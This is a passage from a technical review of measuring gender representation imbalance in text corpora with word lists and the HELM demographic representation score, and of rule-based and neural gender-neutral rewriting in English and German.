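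The list also lacks some plurals, such as "actors" and "spokesmen", though it contains "actor" and "spokesman". Görge and colleagues recommended including plurals but did not require it. They explain that some plurals are missing because they did not occur in the corpus, but "actors" is unlikely to be absent from a corpus as large as the Small Heap.

Görge and colleagues did not report how much any of these errors affected the score. Their totals for the Small Heap suggest that men would still be mentioned more often than women if the errors were corrected. They counted about 592,000 male and 235,000 female mentions, so 71.6% were male. If 10,000 of the male mentions were false, removing them would lower the male share only to 71.2%.

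The errors could matter more after rewriting. A rewriter changes "he" to "they" but leaves "prior" and "god" alone, so it removes real mentions of men but keeps false ones. The false mentions would then make up a larger share of the male total and could account for some of the male majority in Small Heap Neutral. Counting the corpus again without the doubtful entries would show whether they do.

### How the choice of words can change a result

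Word lists have caused more trouble in studies of stereotyped associations, where researchers use the listed terms, called seed words, to represent a group or an idea. For *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 frequently cited papers. Seven of the papers had reused sets from earlier work. In one case Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list, and in several others they could not tell which set went with which experiment.

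They then tested whether the choice of set matters, using the example of a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained word embeddings on two collections of Goodreads reviews, one of romance novels and one of history and biography. They measured how close each of six published sets of female seed words was to a group of unpleasant words such as "divorce" and "jail".

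The six sets gave similar results for romance but widely varying results for history and biography. With some sets the two genres hardly differed, while with others the gap was much larger, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which paper the seed words came from. One set consisted of words such as "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite", which Görge and colleagues would have excluded as associations.

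In *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues repeated the study with their own code because the original code was not public. They reproduced most of its results, including the large differences between sets of female words.

These findings do not apply directly to counting. The embedding measures average over the seed words, so "nun" has as much influence as "she". In a count, "she" has far more influence because it is far more frequent. Two counting lists can therefore differ in dozens of rare words and still give nearly the same score, as long as they share the common ones.

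Antoniak and Mimno advise researchers to publish their seed words with the reasons for choosing them, and to compare the results with those from other sets. Görge and colleagues published their list and criteria and tested shorter versions of it, but they did not report a score for the older list of 171 pairs. That score would have shown whether the result depends on their choice of words.

### Personal names and non-binary people

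Leaving out personal names avoids many wrong guesses. Lists of names usually come from official records, such as the US census, and may not suit text by writers from other countries. Names can also be poor markers of a group. Antoniak and Mimno found that "Harris" and "Robinson" appeared in both of two published surname lists, one meant to represent Black people and the other white people. The lists scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a measure could separate them. First names are a better guide to gender than surnames are to race, but some, such as "Jordan", can also mislead.

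A count without names, however, misses many references to women and men. An article that uses a politician's surname ten times and "she" once counts as having one female mention. Counting people instead of words would avoid this, but a program would then have to work out which words refer to the same person. Leaving out names could also distort the balance between female and male mentions if writers use names more often for one gender than for the other. Görge and colleagues did not test this.

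Their list has no terms for non-binary people. They say they recognise non-binary genders but used two groups for practical reasons and to allow comparison with earlier work. A text could therefore get a perfect score without mentioning any non-binary people. Antoniak and Mimno warn that reducing gender to two categories can misrepresent a text and reinforce those categories.

A third list, for mentions of non-binary people, would be difficult to make. "Non-binary" would meet the criteria, but "they" would not, because it is ambiguous. Including "they" would be especially misleading after gender-neutral rewriting, since every "he" or "she" changed to "they" would count as a mention of a non-binary person.

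### Languages with grammatical gender

Fixed lists work much less well in languages such as Spanish, where every noun is masculine or feminine. "Mesa" (table) is feminine, but it is not a mention of a woman. Translating an English list does not help much, because Spanish speakers often leave out "he" and "she", "su" can mean "his" or "her", and many mentions of women and men are ordinary nouns such as "doctora" and "doctor". A list would need thousands of these nouns, and some would still be ambiguous, such as "policía", which can mean a police officer or the police force.

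Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, replaced the list with a language model that reads each sentence. They gave the model five worked examples and instructed it to do three things:

1. Find all the nouns and pronouns in the sentence, except surnames.
2. Decide whether each one refers to a person.
3. Give its grammatical gender.

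They then divided the number of masculine words for people by the number of feminine ones. Unlike Görge and colleagues, they included first names. They left out articles and adjectives, because these only repeat the gender of a noun the model has already counted.

They applied the method to four collections of text that exist in both Spanish and English, taking two samples of 1,000 sentence pairs from each. For the English versions they used a short list with nine terms per gender, including "he", "him", "man" and "boys". The table shows the number of male mentions for each female one in the two samples:

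| Text | English, short word list | Spanish, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Europarl (European Parliament debates) | 1.39 and 1.46 | 3.98 and 3.94 |
| CCAligned (web pages) | 1.07 and 1.07 | 4.03 and 4.54 |
| Global Voices (news and stories) | 1.43 and 1.43 | 4.48 and 4.39 |
| WMT-News (news) | 3.08 and 3.44 | 6.04 and 5.22 |

The second step, keeping only the words that refer to people, makes the greatest difference. In the first Europarl sample, counting every gendered noun would have hidden most of the imbalance between women and men. The model found 3,531 masculine and 3,131 feminine words, but only about a tenth of them referred to people, and of those 541 were masculine and 136 feminine.

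The English and Spanish versions are translations of the same sentences, so the higher ratios in Spanish do not mean that the Spanish versions mention more men. The English word "president" does not indicate gender, but the Spanish model counts "presidente" as masculine or feminine. Spanish also uses masculine plurals for mixed groups, so "doctores" can include women. Derner and colleagues deliberately counted these plurals as male because they regard the convention itself as a form of representation imbalance. Some of the English ratios are also based on very few words. The first CCAligned sample had only 16 male and 15 female mentions.

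In Spanish, as in English, a few common words can have a large effect on the results. Some Spanish nouns have the same gender whoever they refer to, such as "persona", which is feminine even for a man. These nouns made up only 5.8% of the words for people, but most of them are feminine, so they accounted for 258 of the 1,078 female mentions across all eight samples. Without them, the overall ratio would rise from 4.6 to 5.9 male mentions for each female mention.

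To check the method, Derner and colleagues labelled 100 Europarl sentences by hand. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, found and correctly classified 89% of the nouns and pronouns. But most nouns in these debates refer to things, which are not counted in the ratio, and the team did not report a separate figure for words that refer to people. The smaller open models available at the time mostly failed to give usable answers.

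Derner and Batistic (2025) have since extended the approach to Czech and Slovenian and applied it to stories written by language models. The ratio of mentions of women to mentions of men varied considerably between models and was almost even for some.

### One list for 55 languages

Fixed lists are still useful for covering many languages with little effort. For *The GENDER-GAP Pipeline* (2023), Muller, Alastruey and colleagues started with about 30 English nouns for people and relatives, such as "woman", "father" and "person". Native speakers translated them into 54 other languages and sorted the translations into masculine, feminine and unspecified. A program then counted the words in each class and divided each total by the length of the text.

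Muller and colleagues chose these nouns because even languages without grammatical gender, such as Finnish and Turkish, usually distinguish mothers from fathers. They left out pronouns and job titles. They ran the program on two sets of sentences for testing translation systems, FLORES (from Wikipedia and related sites) and NTREX (from news), and on web pages from Common Crawl. The figures are percentages of all words:

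| Text | English, feminine | English, masculine | Average of all languages, feminine | Average of all languages, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES | 0.121 | 0.065 | 0.128 | 0.144 |
| NTREX | 0.166 | 0.203 | 0.180 | 0.224 |
| Common Crawl | 0.120 | 0.115 | 0.212 | 0.260 |

On average, masculine nouns were more common in all three collections. In the news sentences, they were in the majority in 30 of 45 languages. But only 16 languages had more masculine than feminine nouns in all three collections, and in some the more common gender depended on the kind of text. Lithuanian, for example, had more masculine nouns in the news sentences and more feminine ones on web pages.

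Translating the word lists introduced new errors. The Vietnamese word "ba" means both "father" and "three", so the program counted "three years ago" as a male mention. The Spanish word "padres" can mean "fathers" or "parents". Estonian nouns change their endings according to their role in the sentence, so the Estonian list needed about seven times as many forms as the average list. Muller and colleagues therefore warn against comparing figures across languages. The "unspecified" class consists mainly of words like "person", so it is not a count of non-binary people.

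The program was more useful for comparing translations of the same sentence. One English headline reported that a shark had injured a "13-year-old", without giving the child's gender, but the Spanish version called the child "un niño", a boy.

The English figures also show how much the results depend on including pronouns. With this list of nouns, feminine words slightly outnumbered masculine ones on web pages. In the FLORES sentences, feminine words were almost twice as common, although the counts were only about 28 and 15. The news sentences had 1.2 masculine nouns for each feminine one. In similar news text, Derner and colleagues, whose list included "he" and "she", found more than three male mentions for each female one.

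## Turning counts into an imbalance score

The totals for men and women depend on a corpus's size as well as its balance, so researchers cannot compare them directly between corpora. Görge and colleagues turn them into a single demographic representation (DR) score. It measures how far each group's share of mentions is from a reference distribution, the shares that researchers treat as unbiased. For women and men, the reference is usually 50% each.

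### A measure designed for model output

The score comes from HELM, a broad 2022 evaluation of language models. For each task in which a model wrote text, HELM's developers pooled its answers and counted how often words from a male list and a female list, of 20 words each, appeared. They then compared the male and female shares of that count with an even split. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024), a survey of such measures, describes the underlying standard, which treats a model as free of bias if it mentions the groups at equal rates. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package for testing language models, includes the score and lets users replace the even split with another reference.

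Görge and colleagues found no existing measure of representation imbalance for text corpora, so they applied HELM's score to a corpus. The calculation is the same as for model output, but the result means something different. When a model receives a prompt that mentions no gender and writes mostly about men, the imbalance comes from the model. A collection of match reports from men's football may also mention mostly men, but there the reporters were describing the people who played. Equal shares are therefore easier to defend as a standard for text a model generates than for existing text.

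### The formula

Suppose that a corpus mentions k groups, and that cᵢ is the number of mentions of group i. The group's share of all mentions is

pᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ)

If rᵢ is the group's reference share, the score is

DR = ½ × (|p₁ − r₁| + |p₂ − r₂| + … + |pₖ − rₖ|)

Statisticians call this score the total variation distance. The vertical bars turn negative differences into positive ones. With equal shares as the reference, every rᵢ is 1/k.

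The formula halves the sum because the sum includes every imbalance twice. Shares add up to 100%, so if one group is 10 percentage points above its reference share, the others must be 10 points below theirs in total. Adding up only the differences for the groups above their reference shares gives the same score.

With two groups, the formula becomes simpler. If the male share is p, the female share is 1 − p, and both are equally far from one half:

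DR = ½ × (|p − ½| + |(1 − p) − ½|) = |p − ½|

The score is the absolute difference between the male share of mentions and one half. A corpus with 60% male mentions scores 0.1, and so does a corpus with 40%.

### The Small Heap before rewriting

Görge and colleagues counted 592,243 male and 235,461 female mentions in the Small Heap. The score follows in four steps:

1. Add the mentions: 592,243 + 235,461 = 827,704.
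2. Divide each group's mentions by the total, which gives a male share of 0.7155 (71.6%) and a female share of 0.2845 (28.4%).
3. Subtract one half from each share, which gives 0.2155 and −0.2155.
4. Drop the minus sign, add the two numbers and halve the result, which gives 0.2155, or 0.216 after rounding.

The score is also the fraction of mentions that would have to change group to make the shares equal. Here that is 178,391 mentions, and changing that many from male to female would leave each group with 413,852. An editor who only deleted male mentions would have to remove twice as many, 356,782, because deleting a male mention doesn't add a female one.

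The calculation works the same way with more groups. In the Small Heap, 60.9% of the mentions of five religions refer to Christianity, 19.7% to Islam, 15.4% to Judaism, 2.6% to Hinduism and 1.4% to Buddhism. The reference share for each religion is 20%. Only Christianity exceeds that share, so the score is 0.609 − 0.2 = 0.409.

### The highest possible score

A corpus scores zero when each group's share of mentions matches its reference share. If all k groups have the same reference share, 1/k, the score is highest when one group has all the mentions. That group is then 1 − 1/k above its reference share and no other group is above its own, so the maximum score is 1 − 1/k.

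Görge and colleagues give the upper limit as 1/k instead. This must be a slip, because two of their own scores exceed it:

| Attribute | Groups | Score for the Small Heap | Printed limit, 1/k | Correct maximum, 1 − 1/k | Score as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 0.216 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 43% |
| Age | 3 | 0.355 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 53% |
| Religion | 5 | 0.409 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 51% |

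With two groups, both formulas give 0.5, so the slip does not affect the gender results.

Comparing attributes requires the correct maximum for each one. Religion has a higher score than age, for example, but age is slightly closer to its maximum. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tests models that process both images and text, divides the same distance by 1 − 1/k so that every score runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, the Small Heap scores 0.43 for gender. A score of 0.43 in one study and 0.216 in another can therefore describe the same imbalance if the studies use different scales.

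If the reference shares are unequal, the maximum score is 1 minus the smallest reference share. A corpus that mentioned only a group with a reference share of 10% would score 0.9.

### Dividing by the length of the word list

A group with a longer word list has more chances to be counted. One possible correction is to divide each group's count by the number of words on its list before calculating the shares. HELM's published formula does not include this step. It adds up the counts for each group and divides each sum only by the total for all groups. Görge and colleagues nevertheless describe the correction as HELM's practice and explain why they dropped it. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023), which adapts HELM's measure to summaries of news articles, also uses plain counts.

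Görge and colleagues have a good reason not to divide each group's count by the length of its word list. They want to know how often a corpus mentions each group. English has more words for Christianity than for Buddhism for historical reasons, and the correction would remove part of a difference that exists in the text.

For gender, the choice makes no difference to their result, because both lists have 142 terms and dividing both counts by 142 leaves the shares unchanged. For age it matters a great deal:

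| Age group | Terms on the list | Mentions | Share of plain counts | Share after dividing by list length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 83 | 42,281 | 68.9% | 49.6% |
| Middle-aged | 19 | 6,977 | 11.4% | 35.8% |
| Old | 81 | 12,101 | 19.7% | 14.6% |

Dividing would lower the score from 0.355 to about 0.188 and make old people, instead of middle-aged people, the least mentioned group.

Rare words in a term list can also distort the correction. A rare word adds almost nothing to a group's count, but it adds one to the number the count is divided by. Adding 100 male terms that never occur in the Small Heap would lower the corrected gender score from 0.216 to 0.096, even though the corpus is unchanged. Rare words barely affect plain counts, which is why shortening the age lists to 19 terms each hardly changed the score.

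### Equal shares or population shares

Both HELM and Görge et al. use equal shares as the reference. Görge et al. point out that some imbalances may be acceptable or even necessary, for example if a corpus should reflect the make-up of a population. In that case, researchers can use population shares in the formula instead.

Other teams have defended each option. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) prefers equal shares because they counteract historical bias and make underrepresented groups more visible. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) compares the characters in models' stories mainly with census shares, to measure how much models omit groups beyond the inequalities already present in the population. It treats the census share as a minimum, because a model must exceed that share to overrepresent an underserved group.

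A third option is to compare a text with its source. *Bias in News Summarization* uses the shares of male and female mentions in the original articles as the reference for the summaries. If 71.6% of the gendered mentions in both the articles and the summaries were male, the summaries would score zero, although they would score 0.216 against equal shares. This reference suits summaries, which should reflect their source, but not gender-neutral rewriting, because a program that changed nothing would get a perfect score.

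The choice can reverse a verdict, as Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Should Be Generated?* They asked six leading language models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. Whether that is too many depends on the comparison. Women make up 33.0% of the country's chief executives and 49.8% of its residents. The table applies the DR formula to the model with the fewest women and to the Small Heap:

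| Reference | Reference share of women | Score of a model with 77% women | Score of the Small Heap (28.4% women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chief executives | 33.0% | 0.440 | 0.046 |
| US residents | 49.8% | 0.272 | 0.214 |
| Equal shares | 50.0% | 0.270 | 0.216 |

With chief executives as the reference, the Small Heap looks almost unbiased and the model looks much worse. Nobody would use that reference for a general corpus, but someone might well propose it for a collection of business news.

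Zheng and colleagues argue that researchers usually adopt a reference without justifying it, and they list HELM among their examples. In their view, a justification has to settle four matters:

1. What the researchers are assessing, and for what purpose.
2. Which people's representation counts, and why.
3. How to divide the shares among those people.
4. Which data supply the numbers.

For invented characters, they use the residents of the country named in the prompt as the standard, because the prompt asks for someone from that society. They reject the current workforce as the standard unless the purpose is to reproduce it. Even if workforce figures are accurate, that does not show that a model should match them, and the figures partly result from discrimination and unequal access to education and promotion.

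On the third matter, Zheng and colleagues distinguish giving every person equal weight, which leads to population shares, from giving every category equal weight, which leads to the reference that HELM uses. With equal weight for categories, the result depends on how researchers draw them. For example, if researchers split "Christianity" in the religion score into three groups, such as Catholics, Protestants and Orthodox Christians, each with a third of the Christian mentions, there would be seven groups, and the combined reference share for Christians would rise from 20% to 43%. The score would drop from 0.409 to 0.246 even though the corpus had not changed.

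To see how much the choice matters, Zheng and colleagues generated 51,840 texts with six models, covering 12 places and six roles. They scored the characters' ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation with a related measure that also runs from 0 to 1. Replacing population shares with equal shares raised some scores and lowered others, moving each by 0.279 to 0.355 on average, depending on the model.

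The choice between these two references hardly matters for women and men, because each group makes up about half of the population. The Small Heap scores 0.214 with one and 0.216 with the other. Equal shares are therefore a reasonable default for gender, but they need much more justification for religion or age.

Zheng and colleagues' argument also does not transfer directly to a corpus. They count each invented character once, whereas a corpus largely describes real people and the DR score counts every word that refers to them. The 71.6% is therefore a share of mentions and is not directly comparable to a share of the population. If a corpus described as many women as men but mentioned the men more often, the people in it would match the population, but its score would still be above zero.

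### Scoring the whole corpus or each document

Görge and colleagues calculate the score for each document and for the whole corpus. These scores can differ. If one article contains ten male mentions and no female ones, and another contains the reverse, each has the maximum score of 0.5, but together they score zero.

Imbalances toward women in some documents and toward men in others cancel out only when researchers pool the documents. An average of the document scores, weighted by the number of mentions in each, is therefore never lower than the corpus score. An unweighted average gives short documents too much influence, because a notice with one pronoun counts as much as a long biography.

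Short texts also tend to get extreme scores. A document with a single gendered term always scores 0.5, and one with three mentions scores at least 0.167, because its most balanced possible split is two to one. A document with no gendered terms has no score, since the formula would divide by zero. Scoring single sentences would be even less informative, because the 509,658 sentences in the Small Heap that contain at least one listed term average only 1.6 mentions each.

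The corpus score is the better measure of representation imbalance because that imbalance concerns the whole collection. Document scores are more useful for finding particular texts, such as long articles that mention only men, when an editor is deciding what to drop or rewrite.

### The same counts in other measures

Researchers have also reported imbalance as a ratio, a gap or a rate. Derner and colleagues divided male mentions by female ones, while Muller and colleagues divided each group's mentions by the length of the text. The table shows these measures for the Small Heap and for two imaginary edits of it. One removes half of each group's mentions, and the other removes 200,000 mentions from each group. Both leave the corpus at 50 million tokens.

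| Measure | Small Heap | After removing half of each group's mentions | After removing 200,000 from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR score | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.417 |
| Male mentions per female mention | 2.52 | 2.52 | 11.06 |
| Absolute gap | 356,782 | 178,391 | 356,782 |
| Male mentions per million tokens | 11,845 | 5,922 | 7,845 |
| Female mentions per million tokens | 4,709 | 2,355 | 709 |

The absolute gap is the least reliable guide to balance. The first edit halves the gap without changing the balance, and the second leaves the gap the same despite removing 85% of the female mentions and only 34% of the male ones. The gap also grows with the size of the corpus, so adding a second corpus with the same counts to the Small Heap would double the gap.

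For two groups, the DR score and the ratio contain almost the same information. If men are in the majority and the score is s, the ratio is (0.5 + s) / (0.5 − s). Results from other studies can therefore be converted. For example, the ratio of 3.08 that Derner and colleagues found in one sample of English news corresponds to a score of 0.255. Their word list was much shorter, however, so the two results are not fully comparable even on the same scale.

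The ratio is easier to picture than the DR score, since 2.52 means about five male mentions for every two female ones. But it has no upper limit and is undefined if a corpus has no female mentions. It is also asymmetric, because the opposite imbalance would give a ratio of 0.40, which looks closer to 1 than 2.52 does. The DR score avoids these problems and works for any number of groups.

*Laissez-Faire Harms* measures each group separately with a related score, the representation ratio, which is the group's share of mentions divided by its reference share. With equal shares as the reference, the Small Heap has a ratio of 1.43 for men and 0.57 for women, so men have 43% more of the mentions than an even split would give them, and women have 43% fewer.

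Only the rates per million tokens show how common gendered terms are. This matters because gender-neutral rewriting may make women less visible even if the balance improves. A study that reports the DR score with both rates shows both the balance and the frequency of gendered terms. If it also reports the two counts and the corpus size, readers can calculate every measure in the table.

### What the DR score leaves out

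The score does not show which group is mentioned more often. If the Small Heap had 592,243 female and 235,461 male mentions, it would still score 0.216. Görge and colleagues therefore recommend reading the score alongside the counts, and when they score model output they add an "f" or an "m" to show the direction. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* describes another measure that is positive for a surplus of female terms and negative for a surplus of male terms.

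An imbalance score that doesn't show which gender is mentioned more could mislead someone comparing two versions of a corpus. If an edit changed the male share from 60% to 40%, the score would be 0.1 before and after, and the edit would seem to have had no effect.

With more than two groups, the score can stay the same when a group disappears from the corpus. The Small Heap contains 377 mentions of Buddhism and 724 of Hinduism. If every mention of Buddhism became a mention of Hinduism, both religions would still be below their reference share of 20%, so the score would stay at 0.409.

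The score also doesn't show how many mentions there are. A few sentences with five male mentions and two female ones score 0.214, almost the same as the Small Heap, which has 827,704 mentions. Changing one "he" to "she" in the short text would lower its score to 0.071, so a score from so few words is weak evidence of how the writer usually refers to people. Zheng and colleagues point out a similar limitation in their own measure. It leaves out characters whose group is not stated, so two models can get the same score even if characters' groups are stated far more often in one model's output than in the other's. Similarly, after gender-neutral rewriting, the score covers only the gendered terms that remain.

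Finally, the score ignores what a text says about anyone. "She won the prize" and "She stole the prize" each add one female mention.

HELM therefore included a second measure, for stereotyped associations, which *FairLangProc* also offers. It applies the same formula but counts gendered terms only in texts that contain a particular word, such as "engineer". If those texts had three male mentions for every female one, the score for "engineer" would be 0.25, even if the corpus as a whole scored zero.

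## Rewriting the corpus

Researchers have made text gender-neutral using hand-written rules, small neural networks trained for the task, and large language models given written instructions. Rules edit particular words and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. Both kinds of model rewrite the whole sentence, so they can handle harder grammar but can also change words unrelated to gender.

### One sentence through a rule-based rewriter

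A rule-based rewriter can neutralise "The chairman said he has lost his notes" in four steps:

| Step | Sentence after the step |
|---|---|
| 1. Replace gendered nouns | The chairperson said he has lost his notes. |
| 2. Replace pronouns that have one neutral form | The chairperson said they has lost his notes. |
| 3. Choose the right neutral form for "his" | The chairperson said they has lost their notes. |
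| 4. Make the verb agree | The chairperson said they have lost their notes. |

The first step needs only a list of nouns. The NeuTral Rewriter, which Vanmassenhove and colleagues published in 2021, offers "chairperson" for "chairman", while the program by Sun and colleagues from the same year uses "chair". For pronouns a list is not quite enough, because "his" and "her" each have two neutral forms:

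| Original | Neutral form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| he, she | they | "she left" becomes "they left" |
| him | them | "I saw him" becomes "I saw them" |
| her, as an object | them | "I saw her" becomes "I saw them" |
| her, before a noun | their | "her notes" becomes "their notes" |
| his, before a noun | their | "his notes" becomes "their notes" |
| his, standing alone | theirs | "the notes are his" becomes "the notes are theirs" |
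| hers | theirs | "the notes are hers" becomes "the notes are theirs" |
| himself, herself | themselves | "he hurt himself" becomes "they hurt themselves" |

Vanmassenhove and colleagues chose between the forms using Stanza, a toolkit that labels each word's part of speech and links each word to the one it depends on. The labels can separate the two uses of "her" but are the same for both uses of "his", so for "his" the program uses the links. In the example, "his" depends on "notes", so the program writes "their".

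Sun and colleagues solved the problem with a program that writes out every candidate, here "lost their notes" and "lost theirs notes", and uses GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to calculate how probable each sentence is. The program keeps the most probable one.

In the last step, "has" becomes "have" because its subject has changed from "he" to "they". "Said" stays the same because its subject is still the chairperson. The program by Sun and colleagues finds the verbs whose subject was "he" or "she" and changes their endings by rule. The NeuTral Rewriter passes the sentence to LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, which corrects "they has" to "they have".

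Contractions are harder, because "he's" can stand for "he is" or "he has". The NeuTral Rewriter turned "He's worked" into "They are worked".

### Training a neural rewriter on the output of the rules

Both teams then trained a neural rewriter. They treated the task as translation from gendered into neutral English and used a Transformer, the type of network behind modern translation systems. Such a network learns from a very large number of sentence pairs, and no large collection of gendered sentences with neutral counterparts existed. The rules supplied it:

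1. The researchers collected real sentences that contain gendered pronouns.
2. They ran the rule-based rewriter on each sentence.
3. They trained the network to produce the rewritten sentence when given the original.

Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained their network on about 2.26 million sentences from the discussion site Reddit, which took 6.2 hours. Sun and colleagues used the 15 million gendered sentences they had found in Wikipedia. They added sentences that needed no change, paired with themselves, so the network would learn when to leave a sentence unchanged. Because most of the gendered sentences were masculine, they also added copies with the gender switched.

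The trained network needs no parser or grammar checker, and it can do better than the rules that produced its training data. The NeuTral Rewriter's neural version fixed many of the rules' mistakes with "'s" and with verbs far from their subject. This is likely because the rules get such cases right more often than wrong, so the network learns the correct pattern from the majority of the examples.

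### How often the programs get a word wrong

Both teams compared their programs' output with neutral versions that people had written or corrected by hand, and reported the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the hand-written version

If a program writes "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark", one of the ten words ("dances") is wrong, so the error rate is 10%.

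Vanmassenhove and colleagues tested on three sets of sentences. WinoBias+ contains 3,167 artificial sentences about people in various jobs, each with a gender-neutral version. The other two sets are 500 lines from film and television subtitles and 500 sentences from Reddit. Sun and colleagues used their own set of 500 sentences from Twitter, Reddit, news articles, film quotes and jokes.

| Program | WinoBias+ | Subtitles | Reddit | Test set of Sun and colleagues |
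|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 8.76% | 14.09% | 11.02% | 12.40% |
| Rules | 0.06% | 0.45% | 0.52% | 0.63% |
| Neural version | 0.00% | 0.18% | 0.02% | 0.99% |

The first three columns show the NeuTral Rewriter and the last one the programs by Sun and colleagues.

The error rates make the programs look more accurate than they are in practice, because most words need no change and any program gets those right by leaving them alone. On Reddit, the unedited sentences differ from the neutral versions by 11.02%, so an error rate of 0.52% is about 5% of the original difference. By the same calculation, the neural version by Sun and colleagues left errors equal to about 8% of the original difference.

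The two teams disagree about whether the neural version is better. Sun and colleagues trained their network on clean Wikipedia text, but it had to handle noisy posts, and nearly half of its mistakes involved rare items such as emojis, symbols and spaces. The NeuTral Rewriter's network was trained on Reddit text and scored 0.02% on text of the same kind.

That score also depends on what the test counts as an error. *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text* (Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues, 2023) reports that the neutral versions of the test sentences included grammar corrections unrelated to gender. The team removed these corrections, fixed some mistakes by the human annotators and rescored the earlier output. The NeuTral Rewriter's error rate rose to 0.09% on WinoBias+, 0.43% on subtitles and 0.75% on Reddit. These rates are still low, but they no longer show a clear advantage over rule-based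 rewriting.

### Why Bartl and Leavy went back to rules

For their 2024 embedding study, Bartl and Leavy first tried the neural version of the NeuTral Rewriter, because it had scored better in 2021. It often turned email addresses, digits and uncommon words into unintelligible text, so Bartl and Leavy used the rule-based version instead.

The test sets had barely revealed this problem, since they consist of short sentences chosen for their pronouns. A web corpus is full of addresses, prices, product codes and foreign names. A neural rewriter has to reproduce all of these, even in a sentence that needs no editing, whereas a rule-based rewriter leaves them unchanged. Another team, whose tests of language models are described below, could not reproduce the neural version's published results on its own test data.

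In their fine-tuning paper, which produced Small Heap Neutral, Bartl and Leavy say only that they ran the NeuTral Rewriter for the pronoun step. They probably used the rules there too, since the text came from the same sources.

### The catalogue of 692 term pairs

The NeuTral Rewriter came with 91 gendered nouns and their replacements. Bartl and Leavy considered such lists too short and used the structure of English words to build a longer one. Many gendered nouns contain an affix, a part at the beginning or end of the word that marks gender, as in "spokesman" or "girlboss". A program can search for these affixes without being given the words in advance.

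They searched a sample of 200 million tokens from OpenWebText2, which also supplied half of the Small Heap. They looked for singular nouns that end in "-man", "-woman", "-boy", "-girl", "-manship" or "-womanship", or begin with "man-", "woman-", "boy-" or "girl-". For "man-" they required a hyphen, because otherwise the program would have collected "manager" and "mandate". They checked the results in three rounds:

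| Round | Method | Examples of rejected words | Nouns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading through the results by hand | "ramen", "zimmerman", "camerman" | 663 |
| 2 | Looking each word up in BabelNet, an online dictionary | Slang and words that are not established | 417 |
| 3 | A second check by hand | "boycott", "batgirl" | 355 |

In the third round they also added missing masculine forms, such as "nobleman" where they had found only "noblewoman". After they added and checked plurals, the catalogue had 692 pairs.

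Bartl and Leavy chose a neutral term for each noun themselves. For some nouns, they replaced the affix, as in "chairperson". "Policeperson" is not a word, so they used the established "police officer". Other nouns needed a synonym ("assassin" for "hitman") or a form of the verb inside the word ("hunter" for "huntsman"), and "man-crush" became "crush". To rewrite the corpus, they combined the catalogue with the older list, which covers words without these affixes, such as "waitress".

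The search also showed how often people use the masculine and feminine forms:

| Masculine noun | Uses | Feminine noun | Uses | Masculine uses for each feminine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spokesman | 44,004 | spokeswoman | 14,044 | 3.1 |
| congressman | 4,551 | congresswoman | 419 | 10.9 |
| businessman | 3,830 | businesswoman | 231 | 16.6 |
| policeman | 3,015 | policewoman | 151 | 20.0 |
| cowboy | 1,167 | cowgirl | 39 | 29.9 |

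About a fifth of the nouns in the catalogue are feminine, and they are also rarer. The ten most common nouns in "-man" occur about four times as often as the ten most common in "-woman". Replacing all of them therefore removes about four masculine words for every feminine one.

However, the effect on a whole corpus is small. The ten most common "-man" nouns together occur about 300 times per million tokens, and "spokesman" accounts for 73% of those uses. The Small Heap, by comparison, has almost 12,000 male mentions per million tokens. The two texts are different mixtures, but pronouns clearly affect the count far more than these nouns do, even with a catalogue more than seven times as long as the old list.

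Bartl and Leavy did not replace words inside named entities, which are the names of particular people, organisations, places or works. They give no reason, but replacing those words would damage the text. Neutral versions of *Playboy*, a magazine, and the Dallas Cowboys, a football team, would refer to nothing. Outside named entities, the program replaced every listed noun regardless of context. Bartl and Leavy acknowledge that this may have produced ungrammatical or nonsensical sentences, but they do not report how many.

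### German and the use of biased translation systems

Rules work less well in German, where changing a noun can also require changing the articles and adjectives around it. A program would also have to work out whether each noun refers to a person, because some nouns are ambiguous. "Leiter", for example, can mean a leader or a ladder, and it needs rewriting only when it means a leader.

Amrhein and colleagues avoided writing such rules by producing the training pairs in the opposite direction. They started with German sentences from the web whose writers had already used gender-fair forms, and made biased versions of them:

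1. They translated each sentence into English, where most nouns for people do not show gender.
2. They translated the English back into German. The translation system had to pick a gender, and in about 90% of cases it picked the masculine.
3. They copied only the words that had lost their gender-fair form into the original sentence, so that the two versions differed in nothing else.
4. They trained a network to turn the biased version into the original one.

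The method relies on the translation system's bias to create the masculine text. Its main advantage is that people wrote the sentences the network learns to produce. Any mistakes by the translation system end up in the input, where they do less harm. The team collected 8.8 million pairs this way and also trained a translation system to produce more feminine forms, because the training data would otherwise have contained few of them.

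Amrhein and colleagues tested the network on 1,200 sentences from German newspapers of the 1990s:

| Program | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| No rewriting | 20.56% |
| Earlier rule-based rewriter for German | 15.01% |
| Network, simplest version | 17.95% |
| Network, best version | 13.18% |

The best German version removed only about a third of the difference between the original sentences and the hand-written ones, whereas the English programs removed more than nine-tenths. The German rules had an error rate as low as 7.81% on some masculine forms, but it reached 22.22% on some feminine forms, which was worse than leaving the text unchanged. A corpus rewritten with those rules would lose mainly masculine forms because the rules handle them more accurately, not because of anything in the text.

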